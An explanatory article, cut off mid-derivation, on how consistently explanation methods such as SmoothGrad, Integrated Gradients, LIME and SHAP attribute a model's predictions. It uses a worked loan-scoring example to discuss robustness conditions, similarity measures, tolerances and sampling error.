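# Explanation method robustness: how consistent a single method's explanations are, and why that matters

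## What an explanation method does and what it leaves to the user

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns a statement of what the model's output depended on. For a photograph, the statement is usually a heatmap marking the pixels that counted most towards the label. For a row of a table, it is a list of the columns with a number beside each. People want these statements because a modern model can have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can work out the reasons for a prediction just by reading them. Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model, and a doctor or loan officer may use one to help decide whether to act on a prediction.

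A method has explanation method robustness (EMR) if it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. The term comes from *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) by Schuster and Boge, two philosophers at TU Dortmund. They distinguish EMR from explanatory robustness (ER), which is agreement among several methods with the same goal. One question is whether a method gives consistent explanations when nothing relevant has changed. Another is whether it must do so before its agreement with other methods can count as evidence.

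Some notation helps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, treat an explanation method as a function with three inputs:

a = A(f, x, h)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and h is the method's settings, which are not part of the model. The result a is an attribution, which gives one importance score to each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column. Readers tend to treat a as a fact about f and x alone. The settings are easy to forget because software sets them to default values and the finished heatmap doesn't show them.

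### Six methods and one loan application

A hypothetical model scores loan applications on four features: yearly income and existing debt (both in units of $10,000), number of late payments last year, and years in the current job.

f = 10·min(income, 5) − 3·debt − 2·debt·late + 2·years

Income adds ten points per $10,000 up to $50,000 and nothing beyond that. Late payments subtract more points when the debt is larger. An applicant with an income of $60,000, debt of $40,000, two late payments and three years in the job gets 50 − 12 − 16 + 6 = 28 points. The bank lends to applicants with 30 points or more, so it turns her down, and she would like to know why.

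The methods fall into two broad families, which *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls gradient-based and perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals. Perturbation-based methods only change the input and observe the output, but they have to run the model many times.

**The gradient** measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed: aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. For this applicant the gradient is −7 for debt and −8 for late payments, in points per unit. It is 0 for income, which supplies most of her points, because her income is above the cap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard it as a basic defect that gradients give zero to a feature that matters when the score is flat at that point. The method has no settings in the strict sense, but the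 user still has to decide whether to display signed values or only their size, and the better choice can vary with the data.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

a = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* because gradient maps of images look speckled, which they suspected came from meaningless jumps in the derivative at very small scales. The user picks the noise level σ, the number of samples n and the seed, a number that fixes the program's random draws. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range worked well, and that little changed beyond 50 samples. In the loan model, noise of one unit pushes about 16 per cent of the copies below the income cap, where the gradient is 10, so income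 scores about 1.6. Doubling the noise raises the score to about 3.1. With one unit of noise and n = 50, one seed might put five copies below the cap and another eleven, so income would score 1.0 or 2.2 depending on the seed.

**Integrated Gradients** (IG) compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

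aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum exactly to the difference f(x) − f(x′). The user sets the baseline and the number of steps in the numerical sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the total within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. The check is useful for the loan model, where a simple 20-step sum gives 25.2 points instead of 28.

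No such check exists for the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with zeros in every column, income gets +50 and three years in the job get +6. If it is an average applicant, say with an income of $40,000, debt of $20,000, one late payment and five years in the job, income drops to +10 and the three years in the job get −4. The sign for years in the job changes even though the method, the model and the applicant being explained are the same, and both results are correct for the baseline they use.

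**Occlusion** with a sliding patch covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the score changes. The patch is a square of p by p pixels on an image, and one column or several neighbouring ones on a table. The user chooses the patch size, the step size and the replacement value for the covered part. With zero as the replacement value, debt alone gets an attribution of −28 and late payments alone get −16. A patch over both gets −28 rather than their sum of −44, because late payments do not lower the score when debt is zero. Smaller patches that cover the two columns separately therefore count this interaction twice.

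**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near the input with a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate N random variants of the input with some parts switched off, run the model on each, and fit the formula to the outputs. They weight each variant by exp(−D²/w²), where D is its distance from the original and w is the width of the neighbourhood, so nearer variants count more. The formula's coefficients are the attribution, which includes at most K features. The user sets N, w, K and the random seed, and decides what "off" means. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out a patch of similar pixels.

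The width matters even in a model this small. If "off" means zero, the fit uses each of the sixteen on/off combinations once, and D² is the number of columns switched off, then the score for late payments is −16/(1 + exp(−1/w²)). A narrow neighbourhood with w = 0.5 gives −15.7, w = 1 gives −11.7, and a very wide one approaches −8. Close to the original, the debt is nearly always present, so late payments receive nearly the full −16, while further out the debt is missing half the time. Ribeiro and colleagues expected their weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but Bansal and colleagues later obtained different LIME maps for the same image by changing only the random seed.

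**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when feature i arrives. The attribution is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

aᵢ = average over all orders of v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)

where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. If debt arrives before late payments, the late payments cost 16 points. If they arrive first they cost nothing, so with a zero baseline their score is −8.

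Most models cannot run with a column missing, so the user has to choose how to fill it in, and this setting affects the scores most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the expected output given the known features, then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. Under that assumption, a feature with a constant weight gets a score equal to the weight times the feature's distance from its average. For example, if years in the job has weight 2 and the population averages five years, someone with three years gets 2·(3 − 5) = −4 for that feature. But real incomes and debts are seldom independent. A user can fill in a missing debt from the whole population or only from people with a similar income, and the two choices generally give different scores.

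Exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of features, which means sixteen subsets for the loan model and more than a million for a model with twenty features. Models with many features therefore need sampling, which adds a sample size and a seed to the settings. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, runs a regression like LIME's but derives the weights from the game-theoretic rule. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices of weights as heuristic.

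Here are the six answers for the rejected applicant, with zero as the baseline or replacement value wherever a method needs one. The gradient and SmoothGrad rows are in points per unit, and the other rows are in points.

| Method | Income | Debt | Late payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −7 | −8 | +2 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 1, very large n) | +1.6 | −7 | −8 | +2 |
| Integrated Gradients (very many steps) | +50 | −20 | −8 | +6 |
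| Occlusion (one column at a time) | +50 | −28 | −16 | +6 |
| LIME (w = 1, all 16 variants, no limit K) | +50 | −23.7 | −11.7 | +6 |
| SHAP (exact) | +50 | −20 | −8 | +6 |

These rows differ because the methods measure different things, not because any row contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such differences don't show whether any single method is stable. IG and SHAP may disagree only because they define importance differently. But if IG ranks the features differently on different runs with the same baseline and number of steps, IG itself is unstable.

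Their survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the baseline, the sample size and the seed. One example is a credit-risk model with 14 columns, explained by a version of SHAP that is exact for decision trees. The whole report is a few lines that a bank could easily attach to a rejection. It includes the number of reference applicants (1,000), the fact that no sampling was used, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

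### No answer key

Users usually can't test which explanation method is right, because they have nothing to test it against. Anyone can count a photo classifier's errors by checking its predictions against labelled photos, but nobody has labelled reasons for a large network's predictions. If people knew the reasons, they would not need the method. Smilkov and colleagues say they had no ground truth for their maps, and they compared methods by eye.

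Bansal and colleagues use the common substitutes, checking whether the heatmap falls on the main object in the picture and whether the classifier's score collapses when they delete the highest-ranked pixels. Both checks have a known weakness. The classifier may be using the background, in which case a heatmap confined to the object would be wrong. A picture with many deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may collapse for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the explanation method from errors in the model or from the side effects of altering the input.

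The loan model suggests that the problem is more basic than missing data. We know its formula, but the formula doesn't determine whether late payments should get −8 or −16, because the 16-point penalty disappears if either the debt or the late payments are removed. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley rule behind SHAP gives half to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

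Consistency is one of the few things a user can check without knowing the correct explanation. Suppose a user runs LIME twice on the rejected applicant with different seeds, and debt comes first on one list and late payments on the other. The difference cannot come from the model or the applicant, since neither changed. But a program that printed "debt, late payments, income, years" for every applicant would pass this test perfectly, which is why EMR also requires different explanations for different cases. Schuster and Boge grant that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and claim only that an explanation without it is unreliable.

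### Robust models and robust explanations

In machine learning, "robustness" most often refers to predictions. A robust classifier keeps its label when someone adds a little noise to the picture. This is a property of the model f, whereas EMR is a property of the explanation method A, and one can hold without the other. If an applicant's income rises from $49,900 to $50,100, her score goes up by only a tenth of a point, so the prediction is stable, but the gradient for income falls from 10 to 0.

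The opposite mismatch also occurs. An adversarial example is an input altered imperceptibly to flip the model's decision. The model is fragile to such changes, and a good explanation should change along with the decision. Nielsen and colleagues therefore want attribution maps to stay stable under small changes that don't affect the decision and to change under an attack that flips it.

The two properties do influence each other. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes as for ordinary classifiers. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary classifiers must have averaged about 0.03 or less, so their pixel rankings after the noise had almost no relation to the original rankings.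 The adversarially trained classifiers were also less accurate, at 56 per cent against 76 for ResNet-50 and 51 against 69 for GoogLeNet. Part of what looks like instability in a method can therefore come from the model being explained. Retraining the model can produce steadier maps, but the user is then explaining a different model, which in these two cases was also less accurate.

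## What counts as a robust method, and how it is measured

Testing whether a method gives "similar explanations for similar cases" requires a definition of "similar". Schuster and Boge turn the phrase into two conditions. They write z for a case, meaning an input x together with the model's output y, and X(z) for the method's explanation of that case. They use d′ for the distance between two cases and d for the distance between two explanations.

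EMR-1: if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

EMR-2: if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

EMR-1 requires two cases less than ε apart to get explanations less than δ apart, and EMR-2 requires two cases more than ε′ apart to get explanations more than δ′ apart. Schuster and Boge leave the four thresholds to convention, so calling a method robust has no definite meaning until someone sets them.

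The result also depends on what the tester takes as the output. The rejected loan applicant had three years in her job and 28 points. With a fourth year she would have had 30 points and the loan. SHAP with a zero baseline gives (+50, −20, −8, +6) for income, debt, late payments and years in the first case, and (+50, −20, −8, +8) in the second. If y is the score, these are similar cases with similar explanations, as EMR-1 requires. If y is the decision, it changes from "refuse" to "lend", so the cases may count as different, and the same two explanations would then violate EMR-2. Schuster and Boge allow d′ to measure inputs and outputs separately, which at least lets a tester see which of them changed.

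### Why EMR-1 is not enough

A method can satisfy EMR-1, which some authors treat as the whole of robustness, even if its explanations don't depend on the input at all. A program that returns the same heatmap for every photograph satisfies it, just like the fixed list of reasons for every loan applicant, but fails EMR-2 on any pair of dissimilar photographs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which names the same concept whatever the input. Such a method can get top marks on three of the paper's seven criteria for explanations and still be useless. Real methods can come close to this. Schuster and Boge cite a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which nearly identical heatmaps accompany two radically different predictions.

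EMR-2 also matters for adversarial examples, where the inputs are close but the outputs are far apart. A method that satisfies only EMR-1 might explain both inputs the same way and so hide the model's weakness. A method that satisfies only EMR-2 gives erratic explanations that make the model look more sensitive than it is.

In its strict form, though, EMR-2 rules out some correct explanations. Take an applicant with an income of $60,000 and three years in her job, and another with $200,000 and thirty years. If both have a debt of $40,000 and two late payments, the gradient is (0, −7, −8, +2) for both of them. The applicants differ a lot, but the loan model really does respond to small changes in the same way at both points. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version:

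EMR-2′: Pr[d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′] < λ

The share of pairs of dissimilar cases with explanations closer than Δ must stay below λ. With λ = 0.05, fewer than one dissimilar pair in twenty may get nearly the same explanation. The bright disc still fails because its share is 100 per cent. Testers can raise λ for regions where they already know that different cases deserve the same explanation. The result also depends on how they draw the pairs, because a bank whose applicants mostly resemble each other will find more matching explanations than one with varied applicants.

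The thresholds also constrain each other. Suppose ε = 0.1, ε′ = 1, and two cases are 1.05 apart. If intermediate cases exist, a tester can get from one to the other in eleven steps of less than 0.1. EMR-1 allows the explanation to change by less than δ at each step, so by less than 11δ in total. If a user sets δ′ at 11δ or more, no method can satisfy both conditions.

### The same conditions for models

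Schuster and Boge also give versions for explanations of a whole model. D is the distance between two models f and f′, and X(f) is the explanation of f:

global EMR-1: if D(f, f′) < ε, then d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ

global EMR-2: if D(f, f′) > ε′, then d(X(f), X(f′)) > δ′

Global EMR-2 has a probabilistic form too, like EMR-2′. In the paper's example, a heatmap method should give similar explanations for two similarly trained convolutional networks (a common design for image classifiers), but presumably different ones for a convolutional network and a transformer (the design behind most language models).

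Varying the model exposes explanation methods that ignore it, which the conditions on cases can miss. For example, a program that returns the photograph itself as its heatmap passes on most pairs, because similar photographs get similar heatmaps and different photographs get different ones. But its heatmaps stay exactly the same when the model changes. Tests with randomised models rely on this.

Global EMR-1 is harder to defend because it is unclear how to measure D. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' output probabilities, for example with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. But two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose one loan model uses the income that applicants state, another uses the income on their tax returns, and the two figures always match. The models' scores then match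 too, so D is 0 and global EMR-1 requires similar explanations, although a faithful method should name different columns. Schuster and Boge accept that D must sometimes take a model's architecture into account. Dembinsky and colleagues leave agreement across models out of their definition of consistency for this reason. Their definition seems safer unless the tester knows that the two models also work alike internally.

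### The condition on settings

All of these formulas vary the input x or the model f in a = A(f, x, h), but none varies the settings h, which include the noise level, the patch size and the seed. A method can therefore pass every test above at one noise level and rank a different feature first at another, equally reasonable one. Fixing the seed hides the problem further, because even a very noisy method then returns the same result each time.

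EMR needs a further condition to cover this:

for any two settings h and h′ in H, d(A(f, x, h), A(f, x, h′)) < τ

H is a stated set of settings that the user can defend, and τ is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as "the same". In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) list sensitivity to a method's own hyperparameters as a separate kind of sensitivity. They hold that explanations should ideally not depend on hyperparameters.

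That ideal is too strict for settings that change the question. Integrated Gradients explains why the rejected applicant has 28 points rather than none if the baseline is zero, and why she has 12 points fewer than average if the baseline is the average applicant. Because these are different questions, the two baselines don't belong in the same H. If the bank wants to compare her with a typical applicant, H could contain the mean and median applicants, since few people would insist on one over the other.

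A user can always pass the test by including only one setting in H. The only protection against this is to write down H, with reasons for the choice, before looking at any results.

Every seed belongs in H, because there is no reason to prefer one to another. But among billions of seeds a few will produce freak samples, so no sampling method could satisfy the condition without exception. For seeds, a probabilistic condition similar to EMR-2′ is more sensible. For example, it could require that two randomly chosen seeds give explanations closer than τ at least 95 per cent of the time.

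### "Consistency" and "continuity"

The literature has no settled names for these conditions. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. They use "continuity" for similar explanations of similar cases, which is EMR-1, and chose the word to avoid confusion with the robustness of models. The term also covers slight changes to the model and deliberate manipulation. They use "consistency" for getting the same explanation again for the identical case, across both reruns and changes of settings, so it corresponds to the condition on settings.

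The review has no separate heading for EMR-2. The closest is "input contrastivity", the share of inputs or pairs of inputs that get distinct explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues place it mainly under plausibility, the fit between explanations and human expectations. This placement seems odd, because the problem with the bright disc has little to do with what people expect to see. The review found only two publications that proposed a measure of input contrastivity, compared with 19 for continuity in the neighbourhood of an input, 11 for reruns and six for settings. These counts don't show how many people use each measure.

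In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, use "consistency" to mean that explanations stay similar under small changes to the input, such as noise or a patient moving during a scan. Dembinsky and colleagues would call that continuity. The difference can mislead a reader. The plain gradient is perfectly consistent in the German review's sense because it returns the same result each time it is run on the same image, yet it can change completely when someone adds a little noise to that image.

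Lago and colleagues tested their definition on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, using a network trained to detect lesions. They compared heatmaps from two methods: Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to measure how much each contributes, and Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the network's internal activity. When they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, the network's accuracy remained stable but the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated notably. The dose result is more informative than the rotation result, because one of the rotations they illustrate is 50 degrees, well beyond the "slight image rotations" in their definition. A method that produces inconsistent heatmaps at that angle might still produce consistent ones when a patient shifts a little.

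The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), sets a fixed order of tests: consistency, plausibility, fidelity, and usefulness to clinicians. Only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness, so this order saves money by ruling out unstable methods before those studies. The article gives its authors' views and is not FDA policy.

### How similar are two explanations?

Every condition so far contains the distance d between two explanations, and a method can pass with one choice of d and fail with another. Suppose two runs of one method divide the importance among income, debt, late payments and years as follows:

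a = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and b = (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05)

The scores for income and debt have swapped. A person who wanted to know the main reason would get two different answers, even though the explanations agree strongly by several common measures.

**Top-k overlap** is the number of features that appear among the k highest in both lists, divided by k. Here the top two are income and debt both times, so the top-2 overlap is 1.0. The top-1 overlap is 0 because the highest-ranked feature differs. Two random rankings of n features have an average overlap of k/n, so the top-2 overlap for four features would average 0.5 by chance. A top-5 overlap of 0.6 is therefore about what chance would give for a table with eight columns (0.625), but far above chance for one with a thousand (0.005).

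**Spearman rank correlation** uses the whole ranking. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6·ΣΔᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Two features have each moved by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 6·2/(4·15) = 0.8. With only four features, a random ranking would score at least this high one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or more against a given order. The formula also penalizes a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, although users mostly read the top. The problem is worse on images, because thousands of pixels can have scores close to zero, and tiny disturbances reshuffle their ranks.

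**Cosine similarity** treats the explanations as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The result here is 0.325/0.365 = 0.89. Cosine gives more weight to large scores and ignores overall scale. It runs high when all the scores are positive, as they are in many heatmaps. Two large maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, even though they have nothing to do with each other.

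The table compares a with three altered versions. The last column is the Euclidean distance ‖a − b‖, which is 0 for identical explanations.

| Change to a | Same top feature? | Top-2 overlap | Spearman | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two scores swapped | No | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Bottom two scores swapped | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| All scores doubled | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

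Doubling every score keeps the order and proportions the same but produces the largest distance. The change matters if the scores must add up to the applicant's points, but not if a bank only wants the main reasons. When scores can be positive or negative, the tester must also decide whether to rank them by size or by signed value. Debt, with a score of −20, ranks second by size and last by signed value.

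Heatmaps need measures that take account of where the pixels are. The **structural similarity index** (SSIM) comes from image processing and compares two pictures one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μₐ and μ_b are the average brightness of the window in each map, σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances, and σₐ_b is the covariance, which is high when both maps brighten and darken in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The overall score is the average over the windows. A window that is blank in both maps scores 1, so two sparse heatmaps can score 0.9 if 90 per cent of the windows are blank in both, even if the rest have no pattern in common.

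**Intersection over union** (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, compares highlighted regions. The tester first turns each heatmap into a region R, for example the brightest 10 per cent of pixels, and then divides the area common to both regions by the area they cover together:

IoU = |R ∩ R′| / |R ∪ R′|

If a highlighted square of 10 by 10 pixels moves 5 pixels to the right, the old and new squares share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their intersection over union is 0.33. The top-k overlap for the same pixels is 0.5. When the regions are equally large, each measure can be calculated from the other, but a tolerance set for one is wrong for the other. The tester should also report the cut-off for "highlighted", because a map can have a steady bright core and a very unsteady edge.

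Lago and colleagues used SSIM, IoU and the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. If the image was rotated, a tester has to rotate the heatmap back before applying any of these measures. Otherwise, the method will get a worse score because its heatmap followed the lesion.

### How far a small change carries

Similarity measures compare two explanations, while sensitivity measures relate the change in an explanation to a change in the input. Subhash and colleagues collect the main formulas. Below, a(x) is the explanation of x, and the maximum is over all x′ within a distance r of x.

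**Maximum sensitivity**, which the survey credits to Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation anywhere in that neighbourhood:

max ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖

The **local Lipschitz estimate**, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides each change in the explanation by the distance that caused it:

max ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The loan model's income cap shows how both measures depend on the radius r. In this example, the explanation is the gradient, and only the income of the rejected applicant, who earns $60,000, varies. If r is $9,000, the gradient doesn't change and both measures are 0. If r is $12,000, the neighbourhood includes incomes below $50,000, where the gradient for income jumps from 0 to 10. Maximum sensitivity is then 10, and so is the Lipschitz estimate, because the jump is one unit of $10,000 away. A sensitivity score is therefore close to meaningless unless the radius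 is reported with it.

For someone who earns $50,100, the jump is only $100 away. Maximum sensitivity is still 10, but the Lipschitz estimate rises to 1,000, and it grows without limit as the income approaches the cap. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the explanation can change, while the Lipschitz estimate also accounts for how small a change in the input can cause this. Limiting the Lipschitz estimate therefore rules out sudden jumps of any size, while limiting maximum sensitivity still allows small ones.

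Subhash and colleagues point out that a strict Lipschitz limit makes explanations insensitive to all small changes, including those that alter the prediction. They recommend maximising robustness only under a constraint on faithfulness. A tester can also restrict the neighbourhood to inputs for which the model's output stays about the same. This is closer to EMR-1, since d′ includes the output.

Units are another difficulty. Suppose the rejected applicant's debt rises by 10 per cent, from $40,000 to $44,000. SHAP with a zero baseline moves from −20 to −22 for debt and from −8 to −8.8 for late payments. The ratio for this one pair of inputs is 2.15/0.4 = 5.4. If the bank recorded debt in dollars, the ratio would be about 0.0005, although the method and the applicant are the same. **Relative stability**, which Subhash and colleagues take from Agarwal and colleagues, uses proportional changes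 instead:

max ‖(a(x′) − a(x)) / a(x)‖ / max(‖(x′ − x) / x‖, c)

The formula divides by a(x) and x feature by feature, and c is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when x′ equals x. In the example, the scores for debt and late payments both change by 10 per cent, while in the input only debt changes, also by 10 per cent, so the ratio is 0.141/0.1 = 1.4 in any units. This makes it easier to compare methods whose scores have different ranges. But the formula fails when a feature's original score is 0, as income's is under the gradient, or when the input contains a zero, as it would for anyone with no late payments. Since c does not prevent either problem, users have to add their own safeguard and report it.

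Agarwal and colleagues also replace the distance between inputs with the distance between the model's internal activations. This version suits inputs that look alike to a person but produce very different activations, because a change in the explanation may then be correct. Testers who cannot access the model's internals can use the distance between its outputs instead.

### Average or worst case

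The three sensitivity formulas take a maximum, so a single odd neighbour can determine the result. Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation may vary smoothly everywhere except at a few isolated points and still get a terrible score. They describe an alternative from Bhatt and colleagues that averages the change over randomly drawn neighbours. For the applicant who earns $60,000, with r at $12,000, only incomes between $48,000 and $50,000 change the gradient. Those incomes make up one twelfth of the range, so the average change is 0.83, while the maximum is 10.

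The average is the better summary when the variation is accidental, such as from sensor noise or rounding. It is also easy to estimate, because a random sample of neighbours gives an unbiased figure. The worst case matters when somebody can choose the variation. For example, a bank that wants to avoid mentioning a certain column could try defensible settings until one drops it from the top three. The average over settings would not show that this is possible, because the bank needs only one setting that works.

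Worst cases are harder to find. If 1 per cent of neighbours produce a very different explanation, 50 random draws will miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time, so the largest change in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. For seeds, the largest change also tends to grow with the number of runs, which means a maximum from ten runs is not comparable with one from a thousand. The mean and a high percentile, such as the 95th, are more informative for seeds. If the list of settings is short, a tester can try every pair and find the exact worst case.

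Averaging over many inputs can also hide failures. A mean similarity of 0.9 might indicate that every applicant's explanation varies slightly between runs, or that nine applicants in ten get identical explanations on every run while the tenth gets explanations with nothing in common.

### Choosing the tolerance

It is unclear whether a cosine of 0.89 is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures come with a clear threshold, and they suggest comparing results with naive or random explanations. The loan model gives a reason to also set the tolerance separately for each method and baseline. The rejected applicant, who has 28 points, can be compared with two others. One has an income of $70,000, a debt of $10,000, no late payments and ten years in the job, for a total of 67 points. The other has an income of $30,000, a debt of $30,000, one late payment and one year in the job,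 for a total of 17. The table shows the cosine similarity between their SHAP explanations.

| Pair of applicants | Zero baseline | Average-applicant baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 28 and 67 points | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| 28 and 17 points | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 67 and 17 points | 0.90 | −0.97 |

With a zero baseline, income dominates every explanation, and the explanations for three quite different applicants all have similarity scores above 0.89 with one another. Two reruns on the same applicant that scored 0.89 would therefore be less alike than explanations for different applicants. With the average applicant as the baseline, 0.89 would be far higher than any score between unrelated applicants.

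This suggests a way to choose τ. The tester takes, say, 20 unrelated inputs with different outputs, explains each once with the same settings, and computes the 190 pairwise distances between the explanations. (A similarity such as the cosine becomes a distance when subtracted from 1.) The tester then sets τ to the 5th percentile of these distances. On this sample, the method automatically satisfies EMR-2′ with Δ equal to τ and λ just above 0.05.

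Next the tester explains one input 20 times with different seeds and counts how many of the 190 distances between these reruns fall below τ. If τ is 0.30, the distance below which 5 per cent of the unrelated pairs fall, and 186 of the 190 rerun pairs are also closer than that, about 98 per cent of the rerun pairs agree by this standard. The test needs more than one input, because only some applicants are near a kink in the model, such as the income cap. The tester can use the same τ for changes of setting and for small changes to the input.

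The tolerance τ has to come from the unrelated inputs. If the tester derived it from the reruns, a noisy method would get a large tolerance and pass. The procedure also rejects the bright disc. All its explanations are identical, so the distances between its explanations of unrelated inputs are 0. This makes τ 0, and no pair of reruns can be closer than that.

Sometimes the two sets of distances overlap so much that no tolerance separates them. A useful summary of the overlap is the chance that a randomly chosen rerun pair is closer than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A value of 1 means that the two sets are fully separate, while 0.5 means that two explanations of the same input are typically no closer than explanations of different inputs. The overlap may come from the distance measure, as with cosine and the zero baseline, so it is worth trying another measure before blaming the method.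 The tolerance τ will also come out too small if the tester picks unrelated inputs that ought to have similar explanations, such as only applicants whom the model refused because of debt.

A tolerance set in this way is the loosest one a user can defend, and the purpose may require a stricter one. *Evaluating Explainability* gives no thresholds and leaves each application to define and justify its own. If a bank tells every rejected applicant the single main reason, it needs the top feature to stay the same, so a and b are different explanations regardless of their cosine similarity. If the bank instead lists two reasons in no particular order, it would send the same letter for a and b.

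## Random sampling: seeds and sample sizes

LIME and KernelSHAP both estimate their scores from random samples, so their results usually change with the seed. How much they change depends heavily on how many samples the user draws.

### Where chance enters the calculation

For tabular data, LIME draws its random variants from normal distributions that match the columns, as Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. It weights the variants, runs the model on them, and then puts the columns on a common scale. Next, it selects the few columns that best predict the outputs, usually with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the linear formula to those columns alone.

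Only the initial draw uses random numbers. But a small difference in the draw can change the explanation a lot, because the selection either includes a column in the list or leaves it out.

KernelSHAP draws random coalitions, which are subsets of features that count as known. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the procedure. The chance of drawing a particular coalition with s of the d features is proportional to

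(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. In the loan model this gives each single column a weight of 1/4 and each pair 1/8. KernelSHAP fills in the missing features, runs the model, and fits a sum of separate feature effects to the outputs by least squares. It evaluates the empty and the full coalition exactly, so the scores always add up to the right total.

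If the model were a sum of separate effects, any sufficiently varied set of coalitions would give the same scores. The error comes from what a sum cannot reproduce, such as the interaction between debt and late payments. The scores also vary because the values for the missing features usually come from a random sample of training rows, called the background.

### Why the error shrinks with the square root

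The effect of sample size is easiest to see if SHAP samples random orders of the features instead of coalitions. In the loan model, late payments get −16 in orders where debt comes first and 0 in the others, so every single order misses the correct −8 by 8 points in one direction or the other. Over many orders these misses partly cancel. The variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n, so

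standard error = σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of one draw. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.8 points, and with 400 it is 0.4. Halving the error always takes four times as many samples.

KernelSHAP computes its scores by regression rather than by a plain average, but Covert and Lee prove the same rate for a modified version and find in experiments that the original follows it too. For LIME on images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a sufficient number of samples that grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, which matches the square-root rule.

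That theorem's bound also contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the width of the neighbourhood, so going from ν = 1 to ν = 0.5 multiplies the bound by about 160,000. The bound should grow as the neighbourhood narrows, because most samples then have little weight. With w = 0.5 in the loan model, switching off a single column cuts a variant's weight to 0.018. But such bounds are close to useless for choosing a sample size. The image theorem's bound grows with d⁷, while a similar one in *GLIME* (2023) grows with d⁵·2^(4d), which is about ten billion times as large for ten features.

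### Two features that swap places

Suppose two features have true importances of 0.30 and 0.25. Assume that each sample gives a reading of both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are normal and independent, both between samples and between the two features. After n samples, the difference between the two estimates averages 0.05 and has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The chance that a run puts the features in the wrong order is therefore

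p = Φ(−0.05 / √(2/n))

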